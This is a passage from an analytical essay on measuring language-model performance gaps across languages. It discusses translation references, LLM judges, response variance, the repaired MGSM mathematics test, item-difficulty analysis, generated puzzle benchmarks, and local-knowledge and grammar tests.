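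Correct Swiss German transcripts can differ in more than spelling, because systems usually turn dialect speech into Standard German text and so have to translate. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports a word error rate of 25.6%, or 13.8% on a corrected measure that tries to exclude differences of style. It counts 64.4% of the transcripts as correct in meaning. Training a system on text in the same style as the references can also lower its word error rate without improving its speech recognition. If this happened in only one language, it would create a score gap between languages that didn't reflect how well the system recognises speech.

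### Scoring by meaning

Nobody can list every good translation of a sentence, so a system's score depends partly on which reference translation the test uses. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) scored the same English–Czech systems against four human translations, and average BLEU ranged from 24.2 to 37.1. The translation by specialists in translation studies gave only 27.3, because they had restructured many sentences to sound natural in Czech. A better reference can therefore lower every system's score. Metrics that compare meaning instead of words should depend less on the choice of reference.

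The COMET-22 averages ranged only from 83.6 to 84.9. COMET scores generally lie close together, so the narrow range alone is weak evidence that the choice of reference matters little. But COMET-22's agreement with human ratings also hardly changed with the reference, and was roughly twice BLEU's. For all the metrics tested, combining several references improved the agreement, and most of the gain came from the first seven references. These results are good evidence for using COMET-22 to compare systems in Czech, but not to compare languages, where *XQ-MEval* found COMET inconsistent.

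Metrics that tolerate different wording can also tolerate mistakes. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) deliberately damaged reference translations and checked whether metrics still scored translations higher against the clean references. When they replaced names in the reference with other names, XCOMET scored the translation higher against the damaged reference 27% of the time, and MetricX did so 23% of the time. A metric that doesn't penalize a wrong name in the reference probably won't penalize one in a translation either.

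References also contain mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined the 2024 annotation campaigns of WMT, the main yearly translation contest, which covered three language pairs. Experts marked at least one error in 18.6% of the English–Spanish reference segments and 41.9% of the English–German ones. In all three pairs, at least one machine translation system outscored the human reference. An excellent system can therefore lose points for differing from a flawed reference, and may lose more in one language than another.

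Many evaluators now ask a language model to judge whether an answer is right, which lets them accept any wording. The comparison then depends partly on how reliable the judge is. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models in 25 languages. The models' judgments across languages had an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Consistency was especially poor in languages with little training text. A review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), includes studies in which model judges agreed less with people when judging text in Bengali, Odia, Marathi and Punjabi. Replacing a strict answer key with a model judge may therefore remove the penalty for varied answers but add one for languages the judge handles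 poorly.

### Variety in the model's answers

A model can also vary its answers when only one is correct. The question of when an organisation was founded has no residual entropy if the records are clear, but a model may give a different year each time. This response variance is a property of the model. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that it causes most of the drop in accuracy when a model has to answer in a language other than the one in which it learned a fact.

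Piratla and colleagues' main test was ECLeKTic, a set of factual questions in 12 languages. Each question comes from a Wikipedia page that exists in only one of these languages, and translators produced versions in the other 11. One question, from a Hindi page, asks when Kreeda Bharti was established, and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answers 1992 in Hindi. If the model cannot retrieve this fact in Hebrew, its Hebrew answers should be unrelated to 1992, which they call a biased error. If it is only less confident in Hebrew, its answers should scatter around 1992, which they call an unbiased error.

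More formally, an error is unbiased if the model ranks the possible answers in the same order in both languages but spreads its probability more evenly in the target language:

target probability ∝ (source probability)^γ, with γ between 0 and 1

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% in the source language and two wrong ones 10% each. With γ = 0.5, the probabilities in the target language are about 59%, 21% and 21%. A single answer is then right 59% of the time instead of 80%, but a majority vote over many answers would nearly always be right in both languages. If the error is biased, so that the most probable answer in the target language differs from the one in the source language, more votes make the two majority answers more likely to disagree.

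Lowering a model's temperature makes its choices less random, but it is not a safe substitute for voting. At temperature zero, Gemini always dated Kreeda Bharti to 1986, whereas its answers at the default temperature averaged 1991.7.

Voting must count answers with the same meaning together, even when they are spelled differently, or variety in the language will distort the result again. Suppose the right answer has a total probability of 50%, split evenly over five spellings, and a wrong answer has 30% and only one spelling. Each spelling of the right answer gets 10%, so the wrong answer wins. Piratla and colleagues avoided this by comparing numerical representations of the answers' meaning and by separately analysing the questions whose answer is a year.

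Piratla and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, each question ten times per language. As they combined more answers, the results in the source and target languages agreed more. With all ten combined, the results were practically indistinguishable for about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions and about 95% of the questions on a multiple-choice test that mixed languages within a question. They conclude that the errors are largely unbiased.

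These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem because they are shares of all questions, including those the model answered correctly in both languages from the start. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.9% in the source languages and 49.0% in the target languages, so if a tenth of the questions have biased errors, those errors could account for most of the 10.9-point gap. The questions about years give better evidence. For three of four models, voting raised target accuracy enough that the remaining gap with the source language was not statistically significant. But these questions make up only about 18% of ECLeKTic, so the test could have missed a moderate gap.

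### Shared knowledge and remaining errors

Piratla and colleagues got their largest reported gain, 12 points, by putting the question and five human translations of it into one prompt and asking for a single answer, rather than by voting. This raised the share of questions that DeepSeek answered correctly in both the source and a target language from 23.7% to 35.7%.

| Model | Source accuracy | Source, with translations | Target accuracy | Target, with translations |
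|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 57.6% | 49.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 66.9% | 58.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 39.8% | 36.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 65.9% | 58.6% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 51.4% | 30.9% | 42.9% |

DeepSeek improved in both kinds of language, so its gap shrank only from 13.4 points to 8.5. In the other four models, the gap nearly closed or disappeared. However, besides reducing random variation, extra translations can clarify a badly worded question or supply a name in a spelling that the model recognises. For DeepSeek, translating the question into English before answering worked just as well, at 36.2%.

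Names seem to be a large part of the problem. When Piratla and colleagues left names in their source-language form in the target-language questions, 60% to 70% of the drop disappeared for the Gemini 2.0 models. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) similarly found that models rarely give consistent answers when they fail to match a name across languages, and that adding the English name helps considerably. This is compatible with high response variance, because a model that only partly recognises a name may well vary its guesses. Piratla and colleagues say they don't know what causes the variance.

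If voting in Hebrew recovers a fact from a Hindi page, the model can reach that fact from Hebrew. This counts against strictly separate stores of knowledge for each language, but it doesn't prove that the model holds one shared copy, since the fact may also have appeared in training text in other languages. *PolyFact* (2026) summarises more direct evidence from several studies of models' internal workings. They trace gaps between languages to failures at two steps, mapping a question onto representations shared between languages and turning the retrieved answer back into the right words.

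Neither voting nor translation supplies facts that a model lacks. Even with five translations in the prompt, the models answered between 36% and 59% of the target-language questions incorrectly. They did little better in the source languages, so most of the remaining error is common to source and target languages. Some of the remaining disagreement between languages comes from the test itself. For example, the Chinese version of one question changed the name of a festival from "Rock Basement" to "Rock Cellar".

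The translations also helped much less when the fact came from a language with less text online. When questions from Hebrew or Indonesian pages were asked in another language with less text online, GPT-5's share of questions answered correctly in both languages fell from 46.6% without the translations to 31.0% with them. This subset is small, but four of the five models did worse on it with the translations. Piratla and colleagues limit their conclusions to languages that are well represented in the training data, which leaves out many of the languages with the largest score gaps.

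## How much of the gap remains on repaired and generated tests

A school mathematics problem with a whole-number answer has no synonyms or alternative endings that could be missing from the answer key. If every language has the same problems, the output entropy is the same across languages and the residual entropy should be zero. Any score gap then has to come from the model or the language if the translations are right and the scoring program reads the answers correctly, but the best-known test of this kind meets neither condition.

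### Repairing a mathematics test

MGSM consists of 250 grade-school problems in English and professional translations of them into ten languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google (2025) tested 11 models on it and extracted the answers with a script from Kaggle. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French. There is far more French than Swahili text to train on, so this order makes little sense as a measure of what GPT-5 had learned. French was also the lowest-scoring language for four other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers therefore examined the test.

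The script caused part of the problem. It removes commas, treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops trailing decimal zeros, so a French answer of *2.000*, meaning two thousand, becomes 2. Models also often answered the Bengali problems in Bengali digits, which the script did not convert. Better extraction alone raised Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali from 45.2% to 86.4%.

The translations contained mistakes too. In one English problem, "every second glass" costs 60% of the normal price, but in the German version every glass after the first does. At $5 a glass, ten glasses would cost $40 in English and $32 in German. Another German problem asks how many girls are in the girl scouts, while the original asks how many are not. A model that solved these German problems correctly was marked wrong.

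Some of the English originals were also faulty. In one, Adrien's salary is 30% higher than Lylah's, but the answer key is based on Lylah's being 30% lower than Adrien's. If Adrien earns $40,000, Lylah earns $30,769 according to the wording and $28,000 according to the key. In another, the task is to find how many years pass before a lemon tree starts earning money. The tree breaks even after exactly 12 years, so both 12 and 13 are defensible, and the question has some residual entropy in every language. Peter and colleagues reworded 22 of the English problems.

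They reported the effects of the two repairs separately. For GPT-5 in French they were as follows.

| Version of the test | English | French | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6% | 80.0% | 17.6 points |
| Better extraction only | 97.6% | 90.0% | 7.6 points |
| Corrected problems only | 99.6% | 88.0% | 11.6 points |
| Both | 99.6% | 98.4% | 1.2 points |

The final gap is three problems out of 250. For the strongest models, scores in the best and worst languages ended up within 2 points of each other, and the highest-scoring language was not English. Smaller models still had clear gaps between languages.

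| Model, after both repairs | English | French | Japanese | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.6% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.2% | 93.2% | 87.6% | 90.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 99.6% | 97.6% | 95.2% | 98.0% | 81.2% |

GPT OSS 20B was 22 points behind in Swahili before the repairs and 18.4 points after. Other models did well on the same Swahili problems, so most of that gap must come from the model.

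The result for the strongest models is less secure because of how Peter and colleagues found the bad translations. They flagged a problem when most of the strong models failed it, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again, and tested the models on the new version. If the models still failed, they repeated the process or reworded the English. But models can also fail a correct translation, for instance because of a rare Telugu word. The same process would put such a problem into easier words. The procedure may therefore have hidden some of the models' real weaknesses while correcting the translation mistakes.

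Outside French and Bengali, the corrected problems accounted for most of the reduction in the gap. Averaged over the ten languages, GPT-5's gap to English was 5.4 points at first, 3.9 with better extraction, and 0.4 with the corrected problems as well. The published examples clearly show that many of the corrections were needed, but not how many.

The procedure also misses translation errors that models can correct for. One German translation changed Tuesday to Thursday, but most models worked out the intended meaning, and the researchers found the error only by reading the problem. A better check would have translators revise both the flagged problems and a random sample of the others, without knowing which ones the models had failed.

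### Items that are harder in one language than another

Educational testers have the same trouble with translated exams. They find suspect items with a statistical test for differential item functioning, which means that an item is harder for one group of test takers than for another group of equal ability. With language models, the groups are the language versions of the test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) applied the method to MGSM and to 400 multiple-choice questions from Global MMLU in seven languages.

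They assumed that the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both in units called logits. A model has a 50% chance on an item whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance on one that is a logit easier and a 27% chance on one that is a logit harder. Dhar and colleagues estimated the difficulties separately for each language, from the answers of just over 100 open-weight models.

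The models may be weaker in Swahili generally, which would make every item look harder, so greater difficulty in Swahili alone does not make an item suspect. To account for this, the researchers put each language on the same scale as English using anchor items, the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. If the anchors are 0.8 logits harder in Swahili than in English, an item that is 2.3 logits harder has shifted 1.5 logits more than the models' general weakness in Swahili would explain.

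On MGSM, an average of 48.3% of the tested problems shifted significantly relative to English. The share ranged from 34% to 63%, and was highest in Telugu and Swahili. On Global MMLU, the average was 31.8%, ranging from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. These percentages exclude the anchors, which are the most stable items by design. For MGSM, 48.3% of the tested problems is about 36% of all 250 problems.

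Mistranslations probably explain some of the shifts, since Dhar and colleagues used the original MGSM. Faulty answer extraction would also shift items, because it penalises only problems with large answers. But a sound item can shift too. If small models don't know the Telugu word for *fence*, problems about fences become harder even in a perfect translation. All the models tested had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so there may have been many such words.

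Guessing could explain part of the very high figure for Swahili on Global MMLU. Suppose 90% of models answer one question correctly in English and 30% answer another correctly, but in Swahili they can only guess, and 25% get each question right. The first question has become about 3.3 logits harder and the second only about 0.25. Correcting with anchors subtracts the same amount from both, so at least one of them will appear to have shifted however good the translation is.

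The results by subject are also puzzling. The difficulty ranking of the questions was more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, and Dhar and colleagues conclude that science questions survive translation better. Yet the share of shifted questions was highest in science, technology and mathematics (45.1%) and lowest in the humanities (23.5%). Differential item functioning is best used to decide which questions a bilingual reader should check. Unlike Google's procedure, it can flag questions that the strongest models solve and questions that a translation made too easy.

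### What scores near 100% can hide

The same formula shows why we can't infer much from small score gaps on an easy test. If a model's ability is one logit lower in another language than in English, the resulting gap depends on how hard the test is.

| Score in English | Score in the other language | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.8 points |
| 90% | 76.8% | 13.2 points |
| 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 points |
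| 10% | 3.9% | 6.1 points |

The strongest models all score 98% or more on the repaired MGSM, so a difference in ability that would produce a gap of over 20 points on a harder test could produce a gap of less than one point there. Chance makes such small gaps even harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved all 250 German problems, but a model with a true error rate of 1.2% would do so about one time in 20.

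Training data can also distort the comparison. Peter and colleagues point out that models may have seen the problems during training, which would raise English scores in particular if the English versions are more common online. They accept that strong models have largely solved MGSM and that harder tests may still reveal large gaps.

### Puzzles of adjustable difficulty

One way to get that headroom is to generate the problems with a program. *XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) uses templates for five kinds of puzzle. In one, a merchant trades with several people in turn. Each trade multiplies the merchant's wealth by one number and adds another, and the model has to calculate the final amount from a jumbled list of the trades. In another, the model is told which keys lead from each room to others and has to work out where a given sequence of keys ends. In a third, it has to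 rank players from their match results. The other two are a version of the room puzzle with probabilities and a search for the shortest chain of friends between two people.

The program can make these puzzles any length, and each has a single correct answer. Native speakers had to check only about five template sentences per puzzle, plus a few complete examples. People and rooms have codes such as A1234, so names don't need translating. Since the puzzles are random, a model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

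Jain and colleagues tested four models in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Tamil and Telugu. For each puzzle, they used 20 levels of complexity with 50 questions per level and language, which makes about 140,000 prompts in total. They then fitted a curve to the scores in each language:

accuracy at complexity c = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. r reflects how often the model makes an error at a single step, and q reflects how many plausible wrong tokens it could choose. With q = 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)), which is close to 100% for short puzzles and falls towards zero for long ones. The reported measure is the largest vertical distance between the English curve and the other language's curve. For the room puzzle, these distances were as follows, with standard errors of about 5 to 7 points.

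| Model | Arabic | Hindi | Japanese | Tamil | Telugu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.7 | 53.5 | 47.7 | 42.7 | 45.1 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.3 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 22.0 | 31.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.5 | 16.4 | 12.9 | 4.3 | 12.7 | 1.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12.3 | 22.6 | −6.8 | 43.9 | 42.6 | 6.2 |

The largest gap between English and Hindi for Gemini 3 Flash, 53.5 points, is on puzzles with about 670 rooms, where its fitted accuracy is 86% in English and 32% in Hindi. Over the whole range of complexity, its accuracy averages 53% in English and 30% in Hindi, so the largest gap is more than twice the average one. The largest gap is also a poor guide to short tasks, where the model scores close to 100% in all the languages.

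Picking the point of greatest difference also makes chance differences look bigger. Even so, there are far too many gaps for chance to explain: 59 of the 120 combinations of model, puzzle and language show a gap that is significant at the 5% level, based on the published standard errors, when about six would be expected if there were no real gaps. English is ahead in 58 of the 59. The exception is GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, which found the shortest chain of friends 71% of the time in Chinese and 45% of the time in English at the same complexity.

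Translation is an unlikely cause. A misleading template should lower scores on short puzzles too, but those scores don't drop. For the two Gemini models, the researchers also translated templates from the worst-affected languages back into English, and the models did about as well with these as with the original English. This second check is weaker than it looks, because an awkward Telugu sentence can become good English when translated back.

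However, the non-English prompts were partly in English. Instructions about the format and the puzzle's constraints stayed in English so that failures to follow instructions in other languages would not affect the scores. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that strong models handle such mixed-language prompts well, but they did not measure the effect on these puzzles.

It is also unclear what the models find difficult. A general weakness in reading Hindi should affect all the puzzles, yet Gemini 3 Flash had no significant gap in any language on the room puzzle with probabilities. Most of the models reasoned in English whatever the puzzle's language, so they may make mistakes when copying facts from the prompt into their reasoning. The amount of reasoning does not consistently explain the gaps, since it correlated significantly with them in only two of 20 combinations of model and puzzle, both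 for GLM-5.1.

Unequal tokenization remains a possible cause of the gaps, because prompts with more tokens are harder to search. Jain and colleagues saw no sign that models with more uneven token counts had larger gaps, but they call this observation preliminary. A better test would compare the languages at equal numbers of tokens as well as equal numbers of rooms. If the gaps disappeared at equal token counts, tokenization would be the cause, but people using the model in Telugu would still get worse answers.

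### Ninety-four tasks in 14 languages

Gaps on five puzzles could be specific to those puzzles. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) translated the templates of 94 generated tasks, including algebra, logic, ciphers and games, from English into 13 other languages. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the translations. Two native speakers per language checked examples in ten of these languages, but not in Bengali, Telugu or Swahili, so low scores in those three are weaker evidence about the models.

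Each task used the same 50 problems in every language, and each model tried every problem eight times. The average accuracies below are for two of the stronger models at two levels of difficulty.

| Model and difficulty | English | German | Korean | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, easier | 54.2% | 50.9% | 49.2% | 42.3% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, harder | 36.2% | 35.5% | 34.0% | 28.5% | 28.7% |
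| GPT OSS 20B, easier | 49.2% | 47.1% | 36.7% | 40.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT OSS 20B, harder | 35.5% | 33.2% | 27.1% | 29.0% | 28.4% |

None of these scores is near the maximum, and both models do best in English. GPT OSS 20B does worst in Korean, where native speakers did check the templates, so poor translation is not the obvious explanation. In Swahili it scores 8 points lower than in English on the easier problems, compared with 18.4 points lower on the repaired MGSM. Many of the generated tasks consist mostly of numbers and symbols, so the model has less Swahili to understand.

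Models do not always score highest in English. Qwen3-8B scored 46.3% in German and 45.7% in English on the easier problems, and Gemma 3 4B scored 20.0% in Spanish and 16.1% in English.

Scoring rules account for some of the gap here too. Qwen3 models usually reasoned in English, and when the answer was a word, they sometimes did not translate it back. A model that answered *green* to a German problem got no credit because the scoring program accepted only *grün*. That answer is a failure if the test measures whether a model can give German speakers answers in German, but not if it measures only whether the model can solve the problem.

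Some of the remaining gap looks like response variance. At the collection's default difficulty, GPT OSS 20B averaged 61.2% in English and 46.8% in Korean, a gap of 14.4 points. When a problem counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts is correct, the scores are 84.0% and 80.3%, a gap of 3.7 points. The model can evidently solve nearly as many problems in Korean, but less reliably. However, eight attempts also allow more lucky guesses, which would narrow the gap between any two languages. Qwen3-14B's gap between English and Swahili shrank less, from 12.7 points to 7.5.

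### Changing only the language of the evidence

Puzzles and sums contain little ordinary prose. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, from August 2026, tested how well five models read the same 150 articles in up to 18 languages. The questions, the models' answers and the reference answers were all in English, so poor writing in Quechua, for example, could not lower a model's score. The articles came from the online library of Jehovah's Witnesses, which has human translations into many languages that other benchmarks leave out.

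The main score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. If P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On questions that required inference or a view of the whole article, the five models averaged 0.456 with the English article and 0.078 lower with the articles in the 16 languages other than English and Portuguese. Every model scored lower in those languages, from 0.062 lower for GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.101 lower for Claude Sonnet 5, even though Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score in English.

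Much of this gap may reflect wording rather than comprehension. The references come from the English articles, so a model that reads the English version can repeat their wording, while one that reads the Portuguese version has to find its own English words. If the reference is *to comfort those who mourn* and the model answers *to console mourning people*, only *to* matches, and F1 is 0.22 for a correct answer. Here the single-reference penalty falls on every language except English.

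Two results fit this explanation. Even Portuguese, which models generally know well, had a gap of 0.061. The drop was much larger on questions that asked for a phrase from the text (0.242) than on those about the purpose of an article (0.044), which even a reader of the English version has to answer in their own words. Scoring answers by meaning reduced the gap but did not remove it.

Portuguese is therefore a fairer reference point, since its readers also have to reword the text in English. The average gap between Portuguese and the other 16 languages was only 0.016, but the gaps varied a lot by language. To measure how much the article helped, the researchers also asked four of the models 36 of the questions without any article.

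| Language of the article | Gap to English | Gain from having the article |
|---|---|---|
| English | none | 0.147 |
| Portuguese | 0.061 | 0.087 |
| Swahili | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| Fon | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| Aymara | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Ayacucho Quechua | 0.120 | 0.016 |

Without an article, the models still averaged 0.285, since they could guess or already knew some of the answers. The gap therefore understates how badly they read some languages. On these 36 questions, the models did hardly better with the article in Fon, a language of Benin, than with no article, yet the gap for Fon was only 0.104. This comparison is rough because there were so few questions and the settings differed slightly with and without the article. The same three languages had the largest gaps when the researchers repeated the test with three models on FLORES sentences, so the choice of religious articles is unlikely to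 explain why these languages ranked worst.

Human judges gave the finding some support. They compared pairs of answers from the same model to the same question and preferred the one based on the language with more online resources in 85 of 138 cases (62%). But when judges rated single answers, they hardly agreed with one another, so their ratings can't confirm the size of the gaps.

The gaps were larger in languages with fewer digital resources, with a rank correlation of −0.59 across 16 languages. The correlation with the number of tokens per text was 0.46 and not significant, and it fell to 0.10 after the researchers controlled for resources. This favours scarce training text over inefficient tokenization as the cause, but the evidence is not strong because the researchers counted tokens with one OpenAI tokenizer for all five models and the sample of languages was small.

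## Comparing languages when the test items differ

Tests of grammar and local knowledge use different items in each language, so a score gap between two languages may come from differences in the items rather than in the model's ability. Translators can put a puzzle about rooms and keys into almost any language, but not a test of Finnish case endings. They can translate a question about a little-known Swedish singer, but few people in Korea would ever ask it.

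### The case for local items and its price

*The boys walks* is a mistake in English because verbs agree with their subjects. In Turkish the equivalent is acceptable, because a plural subject can take a singular or a plural verb. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, counted how often each combination occurs in annotated text. When a plural subject comes before its verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time in Dutch and 16.1% of the time in Turkish. If an English test of this rule were translated into Turkish, it would penalise a model for preferring the singular verb, which is the more common form.

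Translation also changes ordinary questions. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) contains questions in 11 languages, collected from people who did not know the answers. The writers read the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article for inspiration, then asked whatever they were curious about. One Bengali question was about the taste of sapodilla, a fruit that English texts seldom mention. Clark and colleagues also wanted to avoid the traces of English that translators leave in a text.

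Local items are a better test of what speakers need, but their difficulty can differ between languages. In TyDi QA, between 46% and 82% of the questions have no answer in the supplied article. If the share were 46% in one language and 82% in another, a system that always reported "no answer" would have an accuracy 36 percentage points higher in the second.

The formula that Dhar and colleagues used for translated tests shows what is lost. In it, the log-odds of a correct answer are the model's ability θ minus the item's difficulty b. For one item asked in two languages, the difference in log-odds is

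(θ₁ − b) − (θ₂ − b) = θ₁ − θ₂

The difficulty cancels, and *The Masked Advantage* (2026) relies on this to compare a model's abilities in different languages. With a different item in each language, the difference becomes

(θ₁ − θ₂) − (b₁ − b₂)

and the scores alone can't separate the two parts. The cancellation also requires translation to leave the difficulty unchanged, which was doubtful for about a third of the mathematics problems that Dhar and colleagues examined.

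### Local questions in 31 languages

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) built *MultiLoKo*, a test with both local and translated questions. They started from frequently visited Wikipedia pages in 31 languages. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (specific to the language) to 5 (known worldwide), and the researchers dropped topics rated above 3. Native speakers then wrote 500 questions per language, each with one short answer. Translators put all the non-English questions into English and the English questions into the other 30 languages.

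A model's score is the percentage of its answers that exactly match a listed answer, and its gap is the difference between its scores in its best and worst languages. The table gives results for four of the 11 models on the half of the questions that the researchers released. Newer models have since replaced all four.

| Model | Average score | Gap | Average gain from asking local questions in the local language instead of English |
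|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4 | 34.8 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3 | 39.2 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 48.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 2.5 | 8.0 | −1.5 |

The first three models have almost the same average, but GPT-4o's gap is 14 points larger than Gemini's. Qwen's gap is small only because it scored close to zero nearly everywhere.

Chance also widens the gap between a model's highest and lowest language scores. With 250 questions per language and a score of 34%, the standard error is 3 points in each language. I roughly calculate that a model equally good in all 31 languages would still show a gap of about 12 points. The gaps of the three leading models are well above that, so most of each gap is not due to chance, but it may still come from differences between the questions in each language.

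Hupkes and Bogoychev tried to separate the difficulty of the questions from the models' command of the language by asking all the local questions in English. The rankings of languages by score before and after this change had a correlation of 0.79, so most of the hard sets were still hard in English. The main exception was Bengali, which ranked 26th when the questions were asked in Bengali and 4th when they were asked in English. This suggests that the models' Bengali was a bigger problem than the questions. Tagalog had the second-highest average score, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the writers of the Tagalog set asked easier questions.

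Asking in English is an imperfect control because a model may have learned a local fact only from text in the local language. This could explain the table's last column, where the leading models answered local questions better in the local language than in English, although English is generally their strongest language.

Questions translated from English lead to different conclusions about languages than local questions do. GPT-4o's scores on the two sets differed by up to 22 points in a single language. Averaged over the models, the two rankings of languages had a correlation of 0.78. However, the 11 models ranked in the same order on both sets. Translated questions may therefore be good enough for choosing a model, but they are a poor guide to which languages need work. Neither set is neutral, since the translated questions are about topics local to English speakers.

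### Grammar tests

MultiBLiMP has more than 128,000 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. Jumelet and colleagues took sentences from treebanks and used a program to change one word so that the subject and verb no longer agreed. A model passes an item if it gives the original sentence a higher probability than the altered one. Guessing would score 50% in every language, so the languages at least share a baseline.

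However, the number and mix of items differ greatly between languages. The researchers kept at most 100 pairs for each type of agreement and word order, so a language with more kinds of agreement has more pairs. Gujarati has 7 pairs and Old Russian has 4,615. All the models in the main results scored 100% in Gujarati, but a model with a true accuracy of 65% would do so about one time in 20. In Old Russian, Llama 3 70B scored 80.0%, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The 20-point gap between its scores is weak evidence of how well it handles Gujarati. Models were also more confident about person (*I am*, *she is*) than about number or gender, so a language whose pairs mostly test person may look easier.

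Which of two languages scores higher can depend on the grammar topic tested. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests words such as *ever*, which fits in *She hasn't ever left* but not in *She has ever left*. Of six models or model series tested on both BLiMPPI and an agreement benchmark, five scored higher in Greek on agreement but higher in Urdu on BLiMPPI. OLMo 2 32B, for instance, scored 96.9% in Greek and 96.5% in Urdu on agreement, but 69.0% in Greek and 83.3% in Urdu on BLiMPPI. BLiMPPI has only 87 Greek and 60 Urdu pairs, so the size of such differences is uncertain.

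*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tells users not to compare its grammar scores between languages. Professional linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, and models had to decide whether each contained an error. One Finnish sentence uses *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand" instead of the correct *Thaimaahan*. The researchers considered only sentences that at least two of five models misjudged, then kept the hardest 100 per language, half of them with errors.

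Each model's score is the correlation between its judgments and the right ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best of more than 50 models reached 0.36. A model that flagged 20 of the 50 faulty sentences and 5 of the 50 correct ones would score about 0.35.

This selection makes small gaps as hard to interpret as large ones. If models know Spanish well, linguists have to search longer for sentences that mislead the models, but they still end up with 100 hard sentences, as they do in Fijian. The procedure could therefore hide much of a real difference in ability. Burkert and colleagues recommend using the scores to compare models within a language or to follow one language over time.

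A second task, meant for comparing languages, uses the same 100 English sentences for every language. A model translates each sentence into one of 29 languages and then back into English, and three other models rate how much of the meaning remains. The scores correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of web text. Using the same sentences makes the comparison fairer, but a model might recover the English meaning from a Fijian translation that speakers would find clumsy or wrong.

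### Baselines and shares of entropy

When the items can't match, researchers can compare each score with a reference point from its own dataset. The invented plural tests show how much the choice of reference point matters. The stem determines the ending in datasets A and D (where one ending covers 90% of the nouns), narrows it to two in B, and doesn't help predict it in C. These are the results for the best possible model on each dataset.

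| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Majority-class baseline | 50% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Relative gain over the baseline | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| Information from the stem | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Share of output entropy explained | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy as a share of the best possible | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The majority-class baseline is the score for always giving the most common answer. The relative gain is the share of the remaining distance to 100% that a model covers:

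relative gain = (score − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

This exposes dataset C, but it gives the model for B only 33%, although no model could do better.

The choice of baseline can change how we interpret a result. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about the grammar of 2,660 languages, such as whether adjectives come before nouns. The best model, GPT-4o, answered 36.7% correctly. All the models beat random guessing, but none beat giving the most common answer to each question regardless of the language.

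Information can also serve as the reference point. In bits, A and B tie. The share of output entropy explained is

I(X;Y) / H(Y)

and this separates them, at 100% for A and 50% for B. The absolute figure answers how much the stem tells about the ending. The share answers how much of the original uncertainty the stem removes.

Gender, spelling and meaning together explain 87% of the output entropy for the Czech nouns that Williams, Pimentel and colleagues measured, and 48% for the German nouns. Ranking the two languages by these percentages gives the same order as ranking them by the figures in bits, because output entropy is nearly the same in both.

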